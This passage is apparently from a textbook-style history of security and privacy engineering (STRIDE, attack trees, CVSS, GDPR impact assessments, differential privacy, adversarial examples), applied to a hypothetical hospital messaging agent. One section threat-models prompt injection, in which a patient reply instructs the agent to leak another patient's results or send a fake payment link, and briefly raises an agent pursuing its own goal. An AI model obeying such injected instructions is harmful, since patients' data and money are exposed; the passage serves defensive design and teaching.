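General principles don't identify what could go wrong with a particular product. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed that every Microsoft product team search its design for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. After a company-wide security drive in 2002, Microsoft no longer considered a product's design complete without a threat model, as its security specialist Michael Howard wrote in CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling*.

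*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a four-step procedure. Suppose a hospital in 2008 wants to let patients book appointments on a web page.

1. Draw the system. The patient is an outside party, the booking program is a process, the appointments database is a store, and arrows show the data moving between them. A dotted line marks each *trust boundary*, where data passes between parts with different privileges. One such line separates the public internet from the hospital's network.
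2. Go through the elements of the drawing and look for the STRIDE threats that tend to affect each type.
3. Choose a response to each threat. The best is to redesign the feature so that the threat disappears, followed by a standard defence, then an invented one. Accepting the risk comes last.
4. Check that the drawing matches the finished code and that every threat has a response.

For the booking page, the second step might produce this list:

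| Threat | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in as a patient | Stronger login checks |
| Tampering | Someone alters another patient's booking | Permission checks on every change |
| Repudiation | A patient cancels an operation and later denies it | Logs that users cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads the list of a clinic's patients | Encryption and access lists |
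| Denial of service | Fake bookings fill every slot | Limits on each account |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient exploits a bug to gain an administrator's powers | Least privilege and checks on all input |

The STRIDE categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes. For example, a patient who gains an administrator's powers can also tamper with the database. The overlap matters little if the list is only meant to remind people of possible threats. Shostack found that telling engineers to "think like an attacker" was useless to many of them, and compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef.

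The method does find problems. In Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), an employee who built threat models with customers reported that every engagement had turned up insecure design. The report does not show how many problems the models missed, and Shostack claims only that the approach is useful, not that it is right.

### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a list of threats, but a real attack may combine several steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) represents attacks as a tree with the attacker's goal at the top. Each goal branches into either alternative ways of achieving it or steps that are all required. A goal costs as much as its cheapest alternative, or as much as all its required steps combined.

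Schneier's example is a safe, which an attacker could open by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination, or arranging for someone to install it badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening in on a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination aloud. Among the attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are then cheaper than bribes.

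The method probably came from safety engineering. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces it to the threat logic trees of 1991, which closely resemble fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of failures. Safety engineers can multiply the probabilities of independent failures, so if two valves each fail once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who needs to disable both valves, because the attacker will disable both deliberately, and the second valve adds only the effort of disabling it.

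### Why one exploit outweighs a million passed tests

Saltzer and Schroeder called the aim of preventing all unauthorised use a "negative" requirement. A single break-in is enough to prove that a system fails to meet it, but designers can prove that a system does meet it only by showing that they have anticipated every possible threat.

If testers send the booking program a million ordinary requests and none exposes any data, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than 3 in a million such requests would expose data. But if a surname longer than 256 letters makes the program leak its memory, an attacker will send one every time. Researchers later used adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail, to make much the same point about machine learning.

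The Air Force learned this from its "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into its systems. Anderson reported that no known team had failed. After one successful break-in, engineers spent 10 to 15 person-years making and testing over 250 changes to the operating system. Another team then broke in with less than one person-week of work. Anderson considered tiger teams a poor test because the results depended on who was on the team, and a failed attempt would show only that the system's security was unknown.

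Publishing the details of a working exploit also warns users and attackers alike. In 1976 the US National Bureau of Standards gave manufacturers lists of specific flaws in their operating systems, reasoning that the manufacturers could usually fix them most efficiently. Some manufacturers ignored such reports. In the 1990s frustrated researchers began to post exploits on public mailing lists, which forced companies to act but left their customers exposed until a fix arrived. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a compromise in which it would tell the manufacturer first and normally publish after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed. Private notice followed by publication became the norm, though researchers and companies have argued about the length of the delay ever since.

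Red teaming grew from the same respect for demonstrated attacks, but its aim was wider than that of the tiger teams. Khlaaf explains that a red team in cybersecurity stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. If the team steals a file on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, the four-day delay matters as much as the vulnerability the team exploited. In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which need not test anyone's response.

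### Severity scores

An exploit proves that an attack is possible, but not that the vulnerability it uses should be fixed first. Large organisations have thousands of known vulnerabilities, so they score them to set priorities.

Microsoft's early scheme, DREAD, rates a threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *DREAD Threat Modeling* scores each from 0 to 10 and adds the scores, while other versions average them. Shostack objects that this makes a judgment look like a calculation, because nobody defined the scales. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), a mailing-list discussion, he describes a company that treats an average of 8 or more as critical. Somebody notices that a threat would fall just below the line if its discoverability were 6 instead of 7, and nobody can say why it shouldn't be 6. *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack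 + Friends Blog, adds that discoverability can jump from 1 to 10 overnight when someone publishes the flaw. Microsoft eventually replaced DREAD with a "bug bar".

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) defines more precisely what assessors should look at. In version 3.1, they record how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to act, and whether the damage spreads to other components. They then rate the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these answers into a base score from 0 to 10.

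A flaw that lets anyone on the internet rewrite all of a system's data without a password or a user's help, but not read the data or stop the system, has a CVSS base score of 7.5, or "High". The score is the same whether the data are a restaurant's menu or the doses in an infusion pump. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, therefore insists that the base score measures severity, not risk. Users can adjust the score to their own circumstances, as *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0* (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, 2007) described. But critics cited in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) complain that many companies use the base score directly as a measure of risk, and that the system ignores consequences for human life. Version 4, published in late 2023, added optional ratings for injury to people.

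Wunder and colleagues also asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of vulnerability and found that they disagreed even on basic questions, such as whether an attack required a user to do something. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. The volunteers may not be typical, but that would not obviously explain why they changed their own ratings. Most participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

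### Acceptable risk as a business decision

Security professionals have traditionally had no rule like ALARP and have let the asset's owner decide how much risk to accept. Managers use the term *risk appetite* for the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take. A hospital's board might accept its website being down for a day each year but not outsiders reading its patients' records. Kohnfelder and Garg similarly thought it reasonable to leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed, so long as the product team identified them and gave its reasons.

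One way to decide which attacks to defend against is to compare the attacker's costs with the value of the asset. Schneier suggests that if a safe holds $100,000, its owner may only need to worry about attacks that cost less than that. This works best when the attacker wants money and has one target. A hostile government may not care about the cost, and a criminal who can use the same exploit against 1,000 hospitals can spread its cost over all those attacks.

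Another way is to consider the owner's losses. If a breach would cost £2 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year, the annualised loss expectancy is £100,000. Infosec Institute's *Qualitative risk analysis with the DREAD model* treats this figure as the most a countermeasure should cost each year.

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb argued in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) that the best amount to spend is usually much lower than the expected loss. In one of the cases they studied, the owner expects to lose *E* a year, and spending *z* on security reduces this to E·e^(−kz), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. Each pound prevents less loss than the one before, so the owner should stop when the last pound prevents one pound of loss. This happens at z = ln(kE)/k, which is ln(kE)/(kE) as a share of the expected loss. Since ln(x)/x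 never exceeds 1/e, the owner should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss.

Suppose an owner expects to lose £1 million a year, and each £100,000 of spending halves the loss that remains. The best budget is about £280,000, which leaves an expected loss of £144,000. Another £100,000 would prevent only £72,000 of loss, so the owner stops there. A safety engineer applying ALARP to injuries valued at the same amount would have to keep spending, because a cost of £100,000 is not grossly disproportionate to a benefit of £72,000.

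The 37% limit depends on how losses fall as spending rises. Half a fence may keep nobody out, in which case the owner has to buy the whole fence or none. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best budget can reach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own general assumptions, and nearly 100% under slightly looser ones.

A more serious limitation is that these calculations usually count only the organisation's own loss. Suppose a hospital expects breaches to cost it £200,000 a year in repairs and fines, and to cost its patients £2 million in fraud and distress. Under the 37% rule, it would spend at most £74,000 a year if it counted only its own loss, but could justify up to £810,000 if it also counted its patients' losses. Fines and lawsuits narrow this gap only to the extent that they make the hospital pay for what its patients suffer. The gap also now matters to more people. CERT/CC,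 the centre with the 45-day rule, notes that vulnerabilities once affected only computer users but now affect people who drive cars, fly in aeroplanes or go to hospital for a scan.

### Threats to the hospital agent

The chief information security officer would begin by diagramming the messaging agent and its trust boundaries. The agent has to read patients' replies and letters from other clinics, which come from outside the hospital. An attacker can therefore write a reply containing instructions to the agent, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker might want another patient's test results, or want the agent to send all 200,000 patients a link to a fake payment page.

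Suppose the hospital buys a filter that stops 99% of these attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This is the 3/n rule again, but now it helps the attacker. Against a filter that stops 99.9%, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which a computer can still easily send.

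Real attempts are not independent. A filter that detects one kind of trick may block all 300 variations on it, but an attacker can also learn from each failure, and a message that works once may well work again. Still, the calculation shows that the officer should not treat 99% as a high score.

An alarm would help more than a slightly better filter. If the hospital blocks a sender and alerts someone after ten rejected messages, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of getting a message through before being blocked. To keep trying, the attacker would have to use many phone numbers, which costs money and may look suspicious.

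An attack tree shows which defences to spend money on. With invented figures, bribing an employee for test results might cost £5,000, breaking into the database £20,000, and sending the agent 300 crafted messages £230. The messages could extract any patient's record, because the agent can read them all. The officer should apply least privilege and have an ordinary program control the agent's access to the records, releasing only the file of the patient whose registered phone sent the message. An attacker would then have to spend perhaps £1,000 taking over a patient's phone number, and would get only that patient's record. The program can be small enough to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The language model can't do this job, because nobody can analyse it completely and outsiders can send it messages.

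The threat model misses the dangerous messages about medicines that most worried the clinical safety officer, because the agent sends them without an attacker. The model also has no obvious place for an agent that pursues its own goal, since the drawing shows the agent as part of the hospital's system. The closest match in the STRIDE memo is the "rogue administrator", a trusted insider who turns against the organisation. Kohnfelder and Garg admitted that Microsoft's products could do very little against such a person.

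The officer should refuse to connect the agent as planned. The officer could reasonably let it run with the program guarding the records, an alarm, a short list of permitted links and a cap on how many patients the agent can message at once. The officer should then hire a red team to find out whether anyone responds to the alarm. The fixed wording about medicines that the clinical safety officer demands would also help, because an attacker who got through could not make the agent invent a dose.

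## Privacy before generative AI: from fair information principles to GDPR programmes, 1973 to 2018

The hospital's third opinion comes from its data protection officer, whose profession began with concern about the people who keep records. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare set up the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems to study computerised records about individuals. Its chairman, Willis Ware, had recently led a Defense Department study of computer security, but the committee described its central concern as "the relationship between individuals and recordkeeping organizations".

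### From five principles to a regulation

The committee's 1973 report proposed a code of five principles, its central contribution according to EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices*. The computer company Control Data publicly endorsed all five, and Creative Computing (1976) printed its version. In paraphrase:

- Nobody should keep a secret system of personal records.
- People should be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
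- People should be able to stop an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People should be able to correct or contest their records.
- Organisations should make sure that the data are reliable and guard them against misuse.

Security engineers of the time would have seen only the fifth principle as part of their job. A hospital breaks the third principle when it uses appointment records to sell insurance. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the report among the more significant influences on that act, which restrained federal agencies but did not cover most companies.

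The principles spread abroad partly for commercial reasons. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, feared that conflicting privacy laws would obstruct international business. The OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) therefore set out to reconcile privacy with the free flow of information. Under the eight principles, listed in IAPP's *OECD Guidelines*, organisations should limit the data they collect, keep it accurate, state their purposes, keep to those purposes, protect the data, be open about their practices, let people see and challenge their records, and be accountable for following these principles. The purpose rules, which the OECD (2013) kept when it revised the guidelines, require an organisation to state its purposes no later than when it collects the data. It may then use the data only for those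 purposes or compatible ones, unless the person consents or the law authorises another use.

The guidelines were not binding, but many countries modelled laws on them. In 1995 the EU adopted a directive that required its members to pass laws, but these differed. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the directive with a single law that has applied directly in all member states since 25 May 2018. It also dropped a general duty to notify regulators of data processing, because notification was expensive and did not always protect people. Organisations must now assess their riskiest processing themselves. Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

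### Harm without measurable damage

The GDPR treats data protection as a fundamental right. An organisation therefore wrongs a person by handling their data unlawfully, even if the person loses no money and never finds out. Anyone who thinks this has happened to them may complain to a regulator without showing damage, and the organisation can't defend an unlawful use by showing that nobody was harmed. The regulation does require the right to be balanced against other rights.

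To receive compensation, a claimant must have suffered "material or non-material damage". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an infringement alone is not enough, but it held that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

American courts have been much stricter. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages in federal court because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because TransUnion had not sent the false alert to anyone.

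Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, argue that such courts recognise too few kinds of harm. They distinguish seven, which a single misdirected hospital message could illustrate:

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A violent former partner learns when the patient will be at the clinic |
| Economic | A fraudster uses the details to impersonate the patient |
| Reputational | Neighbours hear about treatment for addiction |
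| Psychological | The patient lies awake wondering who has read the result |
| Autonomy | The patient can no longer choose who knows |
| Discrimination | An employer learns of a pregnancy and withdraws a job offer |
| Relationship | The patient stops confiding in the doctor |

Citron and Solove also point out that small harms add up. If a company sends an unwanted message to 40 million people and each spends a minute dealing with it, they lose 76 years between them, but nobody will sue over a minute. Citron and Solove would therefore not require proof of harm when it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit, for example when the aim is to deter the company.

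A privacy officer can use the rights-based approach to identify that something is wrong, but not to judge how bad it is. The typology helps the officer estimate severity, which a DPIA requires. It may still miss some of what bothers people, because it grew out of American case law. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) objects that, according to empirical research, people experience privacy harms very differently.

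### What a GDPR programme consists of

The GDPR puts most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles data on the controller's behalf is a *processor*. The hospital would be the controller for its messaging agent, and the company that rents out the language model would normally be a processor. Their contract must require the processor to act only on the hospital's documented instructions. If the company used patients' messages for its own purposes, it would legally count as a controller for that use.

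A controller must have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of data. Using health data requires a further justification, such as providing care through people bound by professional secrecy. The controller must also collect no more data than the purpose requires, keep them accurate, delete them when no longer needed, and answer people's requests about their own data, normally within a month.

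Article 30 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep a written record of why they process personal data, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, how long they will keep the data and how they protect it. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt in some cases, but not if they hold health data.

Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, as must organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. Managers may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. This independence also limits the officer's role, because someone who must not have a conflict of interests can hardly make the decisions he or she has to monitor.

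Article 25 requires controllers to build in data protection both when they choose a system and when they run it. By default, the system may use only the data that each purpose needs. For instance, a booking form should not require a date of birth if a reference number would do. The law lets controllers take cost into account, but it has no equivalent of Asquith's "gross disproportion" test, so it is less clear how much they must spend.

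Article 33 requires an organisation to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 34 normally requires it to tell the people affected too if the risk to them is high. Breaches include accidents, such as putting a letter in the wrong envelope. Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties on design, records, breaches or DPIAs.

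Some of these rules may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows them marked on the regulation's text. Member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

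### A DPIA step by step

Article 35 of the GDPR sets out what a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must contain but does not prescribe a format. The most complete early guide is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which the EU's national regulators wrote together.

**Deciding whether a DPIA is needed.** The law requires one whenever processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It names three cases: extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. For everything else, the regulators offer nine criteria:

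1. Evaluating or scoring people, as in a credit check
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. Systematic monitoring
4. Sensitive or highly personal data, including medical records and diaries
5. Processing on a large scale
6. Combining datasets in ways that people would not reasonably expect
7. Data about vulnerable people, such as children, employees or patients
8. New technology, or a new use of existing technology
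9. Processing that can keep people from exercising a right or getting a service or contract, such as a loan

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria calls for a DPIA, though one is sometimes enough. But the regulation says a DPIA should not be mandatory for a doctor working alone, who meets two criteria by holding sensitive data about vulnerable people. A controller that meets the criteria but decides against a DPIA should record its reasons and the data protection officer's view.

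The controller describes the processing by recording what data it will use, for what purpose, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It also lists whatever the data depend on, including computers, staff and paper.

To test necessity and proportionality, the controller has to justify the purpose of processing personal data and show that it could not achieve that purpose with less data. Security and safety engineering have no exact equivalent. Safety engineers use ALARP to judge whether another precaution would be worth its cost, and security engineers use threat models to work out how someone might attack a system, but both normally assume that the organisation will build the system.

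**Assessing the risks to people.** The Working Party's checklist covers three events: illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data, and the disappearance of data. These match the security profession's confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the controller must judge likelihood and severity from the point of view of the people concerned. The Working Party contrasts this with information security, which focuses on the organisation. None of the three events covers a hospital that deliberately sells its appointment records. If the controller treats the necessity test as a formality, a DPIA can easily become a security review.

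**Choosing measures.** For personal data on laptops, suitable measures might be full-disk encryption, access controls and secure backups. Insurance doesn't count, because it pays the organisation without reducing the patient's risk. The controller must seek the data protection officer's advice and, where appropriate, the views of the affected people or their representatives. If it goes against those views, it should record its reasons.

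The Working Party interprets Article 36 of the GDPR as requiring a controller to consult the regulator when the residual risk, after protective measures, is high. Read literally, the article requires consultation whenever the risk would be high without those measures, which would include almost every DPIA. The Working Party's examples of high residual risk are consequences that people may never overcome, such as a threat to their life or the loss of their job, and risks that will obviously materialise. The regulator has eight weeks to respond if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take another six for a complex case. It can also forbid the processing. A safety engineer may accept a High risk if a sufficiently senior official signs for it, but a controller with a high residual risk must consult a regulator outside its own organisation.

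The controller should repeat the assessment when the risk changes, for example after adopting new technology or finding a new use for old data.

### Documents as evidence

The OECD's accountability principle made controllers answerable for following the other principles. The GDPR also required them to be able to demonstrate compliance. As with Asquith's mine owner, the burden falls on whoever creates the risk. The evidence is mostly documents: records of processing, contracts, training logs, breach reports and DPIAs. The Working Party describes a DPIA as "a process for building and demonstrating compliance".

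Such documents can show that an organisation considered a problem before it acted, and who decided what, which gives investigators somewhere to start. They can't show whether an attacker could get in, or how often the organisation discloses data by mistake, which would take testing. In 2017 the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik found the draft DPIA criteria "pretty weak" and worried that they would water the assessment down. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) has since announced a common DPIA template for Europe, which should make assessments easier to compare but also easier to fill in without much thought.

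Whether privacy offices achieve more than paperwork is disputed. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, in the United States and four European countries. They report that the strongest offices were in the United States and Germany. The American result was surprising because the country's privacy law looked weak on paper. But the Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without having defined them precisely, and new laws required companies to disclose their breaches. Leading officers responded by considering what customers would expect as well as what the law required. They had access to top management and placed privacy staff inside business units. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, officers focused more on complying with them.

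For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman looked further down the organisation and interviewed engineers, other technologists and lawyers who drafted privacy notices. The engineers tended to understand privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and privacy barely affected their designs. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argues that companies had left compliance staff and outside vendors to interpret the law, and that policies, checklists and assessments had become substitutes for actual protection. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's similar finding about American employment law, that courts came to accept companies' anti-discrimination offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

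The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bamberger and Mulligan chose the best offices and mostly heard from the people who ran them. An officer can sincerely hold a broad view of privacy that never reaches the engineers. Neither side measured the most important outcome, whether customers of companies with strong offices suffered fewer privacy violations. Waldman's findings suggest an easy way to check any DPIA, which is to ask the engineers what they changed because of it. If they changed nothing, either the original design was very good or the assessment was symbolic.

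### LINDDUN and differential privacy

Engineers have developed privacy methods of their own that produce something other than a compliance file. LINDDUN, which Deng, Wuyts and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium published in *A Privacy Threat Analysis Framework* (2011), adapts the STRIDE procedure. Analysts draw the same kind of diagram, then search each part of it for seven threats to the people whose data pass through. For the hospital's booking page of 2008, they might find these:

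| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Linkability | Someone works out that two unnamed bookings belong to the same patient |
| Identifiability | A postcode and birth date reveal who that patient is |
| Non-repudiation | A patient cannot deny having booked a visit to a sexual health clinic |
| Detectability | The login page reveals that an email address has an account with the addiction clinic |
| Disclosure of information | A stranger reads the bookings |
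| Unawareness | Patients do not realise that the hospital stores their reason for visiting |
| Non-compliance | The hospital keeps bookings for longer than it promised |

The third row reverses STRIDE, which treats a patient's denial as the threat and logs that nobody can edit as the defence. A privacy engineer may see those logs as the threat. The hospital has to decide which threat matters more for each kind of record, and it may not notice that it has a choice if only one of the two engineers examines the design.

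*Differential privacy* addresses the narrower problem of how to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Suppose a snooper knows that 41 people other than Mary attended a hospital's HIV clinic last month, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she did too. If the hospital publishes the exact number of patients who attended, the snooper will know for certain whether Mary was one of them.

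Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a remedy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). The hospital adds a random amount to the figure, so that any result it might publish is almost as likely without Mary's record as with it. Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible results,

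P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.72, so no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with Mary's record as without it. The snooper began with odds of 1 to 9 that Mary attended, which is a probability of 10%. The published figure can raise these odds to at most 2.72 to 9, or about 23%.

For a simple count, the hospital can do this by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. With ε at 1, the published figure will be within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters for a clinic with 2,000 patients, but it makes the figure for a clinic with four patients nearly useless.

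The guarantee weakens with repetition because the epsilons add up. After ten such figures, each with fresh noise, the total is 10, and the snooper's odds could in the worst case rise about 22,000-fold. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang and colleagues found that Apple's system used an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each item of data a computer submitted, but allowed a total of up to 16 a day. With a total of 16, the odds could in the worst case rise almost 9 million-fold, which makes the guarantee very weak.

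Differential privacy gives the profession a provable numerical limit on privacy loss, ε, which the GDPR lacks. People still have to choose an acceptable ε, much as HSE had to choose its limits for tolerable risk. The technique can't protect the hospital agent's messages, because it adds random noise and a patient needs to know the real time of the appointment.

### The hospital agent under the GDPR

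The hospital clearly needs a DPIA, because it will process the health data of 200,000 patients. The agent also meets at least four of the nine criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and new technology. The hospital probably doesn't need the patients' consent, since it can rely on its public task and the provision of care. (Whether the agent also makes automated decisions under Article 22 is a question for the next section.)

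The necessity test causes the first real difficulty. If, as assumed earlier, about 500 of the daily messages concern medicines or preparation for a procedure, the other 9,500 require little more than a name, a phone number, a time and a place. Yet the hospital plans to let the agent read test results and doctors' notes for all of them. The chief information security officer's gatekeeping program would release only one patient's file at a time, but it would release the whole file. The data protection officer should ask for a program that releases only the fields each type of message needs, because the necessity test applies whether or not anyone attacks the system.

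Suppose the agent sends 1 message in 10,000 to the wrong person, perhaps because a patient's old phone number now belongs to somebody else. One day it sends a woman's positive test for a sexually transmitted infection to a stranger. The hospital has wronged her by disclosing her health data without authority. The other 9,999 messages that day may all have been correct and useful, but they do not offset the wrong, because the patients who received them cannot waive her rights.

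A regulator setting a fine must consider how many people were affected and how badly. Article 32 requires only security "appropriate to the risk", and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's precautions were inadequate. But at this rate the hospital should expect about 365 misdirected messages a year. It would have to document each one it discovered, decide within 72 hours whether to notify the regulator, and in serious cases tell the patient.

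The hospital would discover very few of the misdirected messages, because the morning check covers only 1% of messages and the text may look normal if only the phone number is wrong. The 72 hours for reporting a breach start when the hospital becomes aware of it, so a hospital that checks less has less to report. The GDPR partly closes this loophole by expecting controllers to have measures that detect breaches promptly. The simplest measure would be a reply option for people who have received somebody else's message.

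The officer should advise against the plan as it stands. The residual risk is high under the Working Party's test because disclosures will obviously occur, so if the hospital insists on the plan, it must consult the regulator before starting. A safer design would keep clinical details out of text messages. Each text would only notify the patient that the hospital has sent a message, which the patient would log in to read. A stranger, or a relative who glanced at the patient's phone, would then learn almost nothing.

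The privacy officer's demands sometimes conflict with the clinical safety officer's. An agent that sees less of the record is less likely to disclose it, but also less likely to notice that a patient's new tablets make the standard instructions dangerous. Copying doses directly from the prescribing system would satisfy both officers, because the language model would not need to read the notes. The DPIA covers the hospital's purposes for using the data, but not whether the agent might have learned to pursue a different one.

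## First attempts to apply the three practices to machine learning, 2013 to 2022

Programmers wrote every rule in the hospital's 2008 booking page, so an engineer could in principle read them. A machine learning model instead gets its behaviour from a training process, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a set of examples. People find the weights very hard to interpret. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) concludes that developers can't rely on software safety engineering alone for such systems, because its methods assume that people explicitly programmed whatever controls the system. Security and privacy staff had also depended on readable rules. A reference monitor has to be small enough to analyse completely, and a bank could once explain a refused loan by pointing to its lending policy.

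### Adversarial examples

Security researchers found their first big machine learning problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), although the paper gave no security motive. Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier fail by changing pictures so slightly that people hardly noticed. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) treated a picture as a list *x* of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the classifier as a function *f* that gives each picture a label. The method was to choose a wrong label *l* and look for the smallest change *r* such that f(x + r) = l, with all the pixels still between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest change is hard, so the search was approximate. It succeeded on every picture and network tested. In one series, the network labelled all the altered pictures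 "ostrich".

In tests on handwritten digits, one small network still read every digit correctly after researchers added random noise of size 0.1. Changes little more than half that size, tailored to the network, made it misread every one. Digits altered to fool a second network also fooled the first about 20% of the time. An attacker who can't see a company's model can therefore build a similar one and use it to develop attacks.

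### The knocked-over stop sign

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences. Most assumed the same attacker, who receives a random picture and may change it only within a small limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that hardly anyone attacks a real system like this. (One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had also worked on the 2013 paper.) They classified attackers by what the altered input has to preserve:

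| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A thief wants to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| A message or function | A spammer's email still has to advertise something |
| An innocent appearance | A banned visitor has to get past both a camera and the guards |
| The content of a particular item | A pirated boxing match must still be worth watching |
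| Everything a person could notice | They found no convincing example |

Researchers often justified their work with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

Some defences made matters worse because they caused more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which an attacker can exploit by submitting ordinary pictures until one fails. A defence that lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on ordinary inputs and raises it by 13 points on attacked ones would improve overall accuracy only if attackers supplied more than 1 in 14 inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best available defence for handwritten digits by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. They typically needed six tries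 to cause an error.

This was a good objection to the threat model, though it doesn't make the underlying weakness harmless. Researchers still consider the weakness unsolved, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows. But attackers can usually type whatever they like into a language model, so invisible changes matter less to security staff now than the literature of 2018 suggests.

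### Interviews with 28 organisations, and MITRE ATLAS

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a machine learning developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for Microsoft. The introduction to their paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports that 25 of the 28 (89%) lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The detailed results give 22 of 25 (88%), because they exclude three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily.

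Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so general ignorance of security can't be the explanation. One analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that Google and other companies had already made their popular toolkits, such as TensorFlow, resistant to attack. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

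The interviewers also asked which attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, despite all the research on them. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

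The sample was small, contained no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe, but later studies had similar findings. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 practitioners, who had little awareness of security and privacy threats because their employers put functionality first. Yet *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews that provided evidence of rudimentary attacks on real systems.

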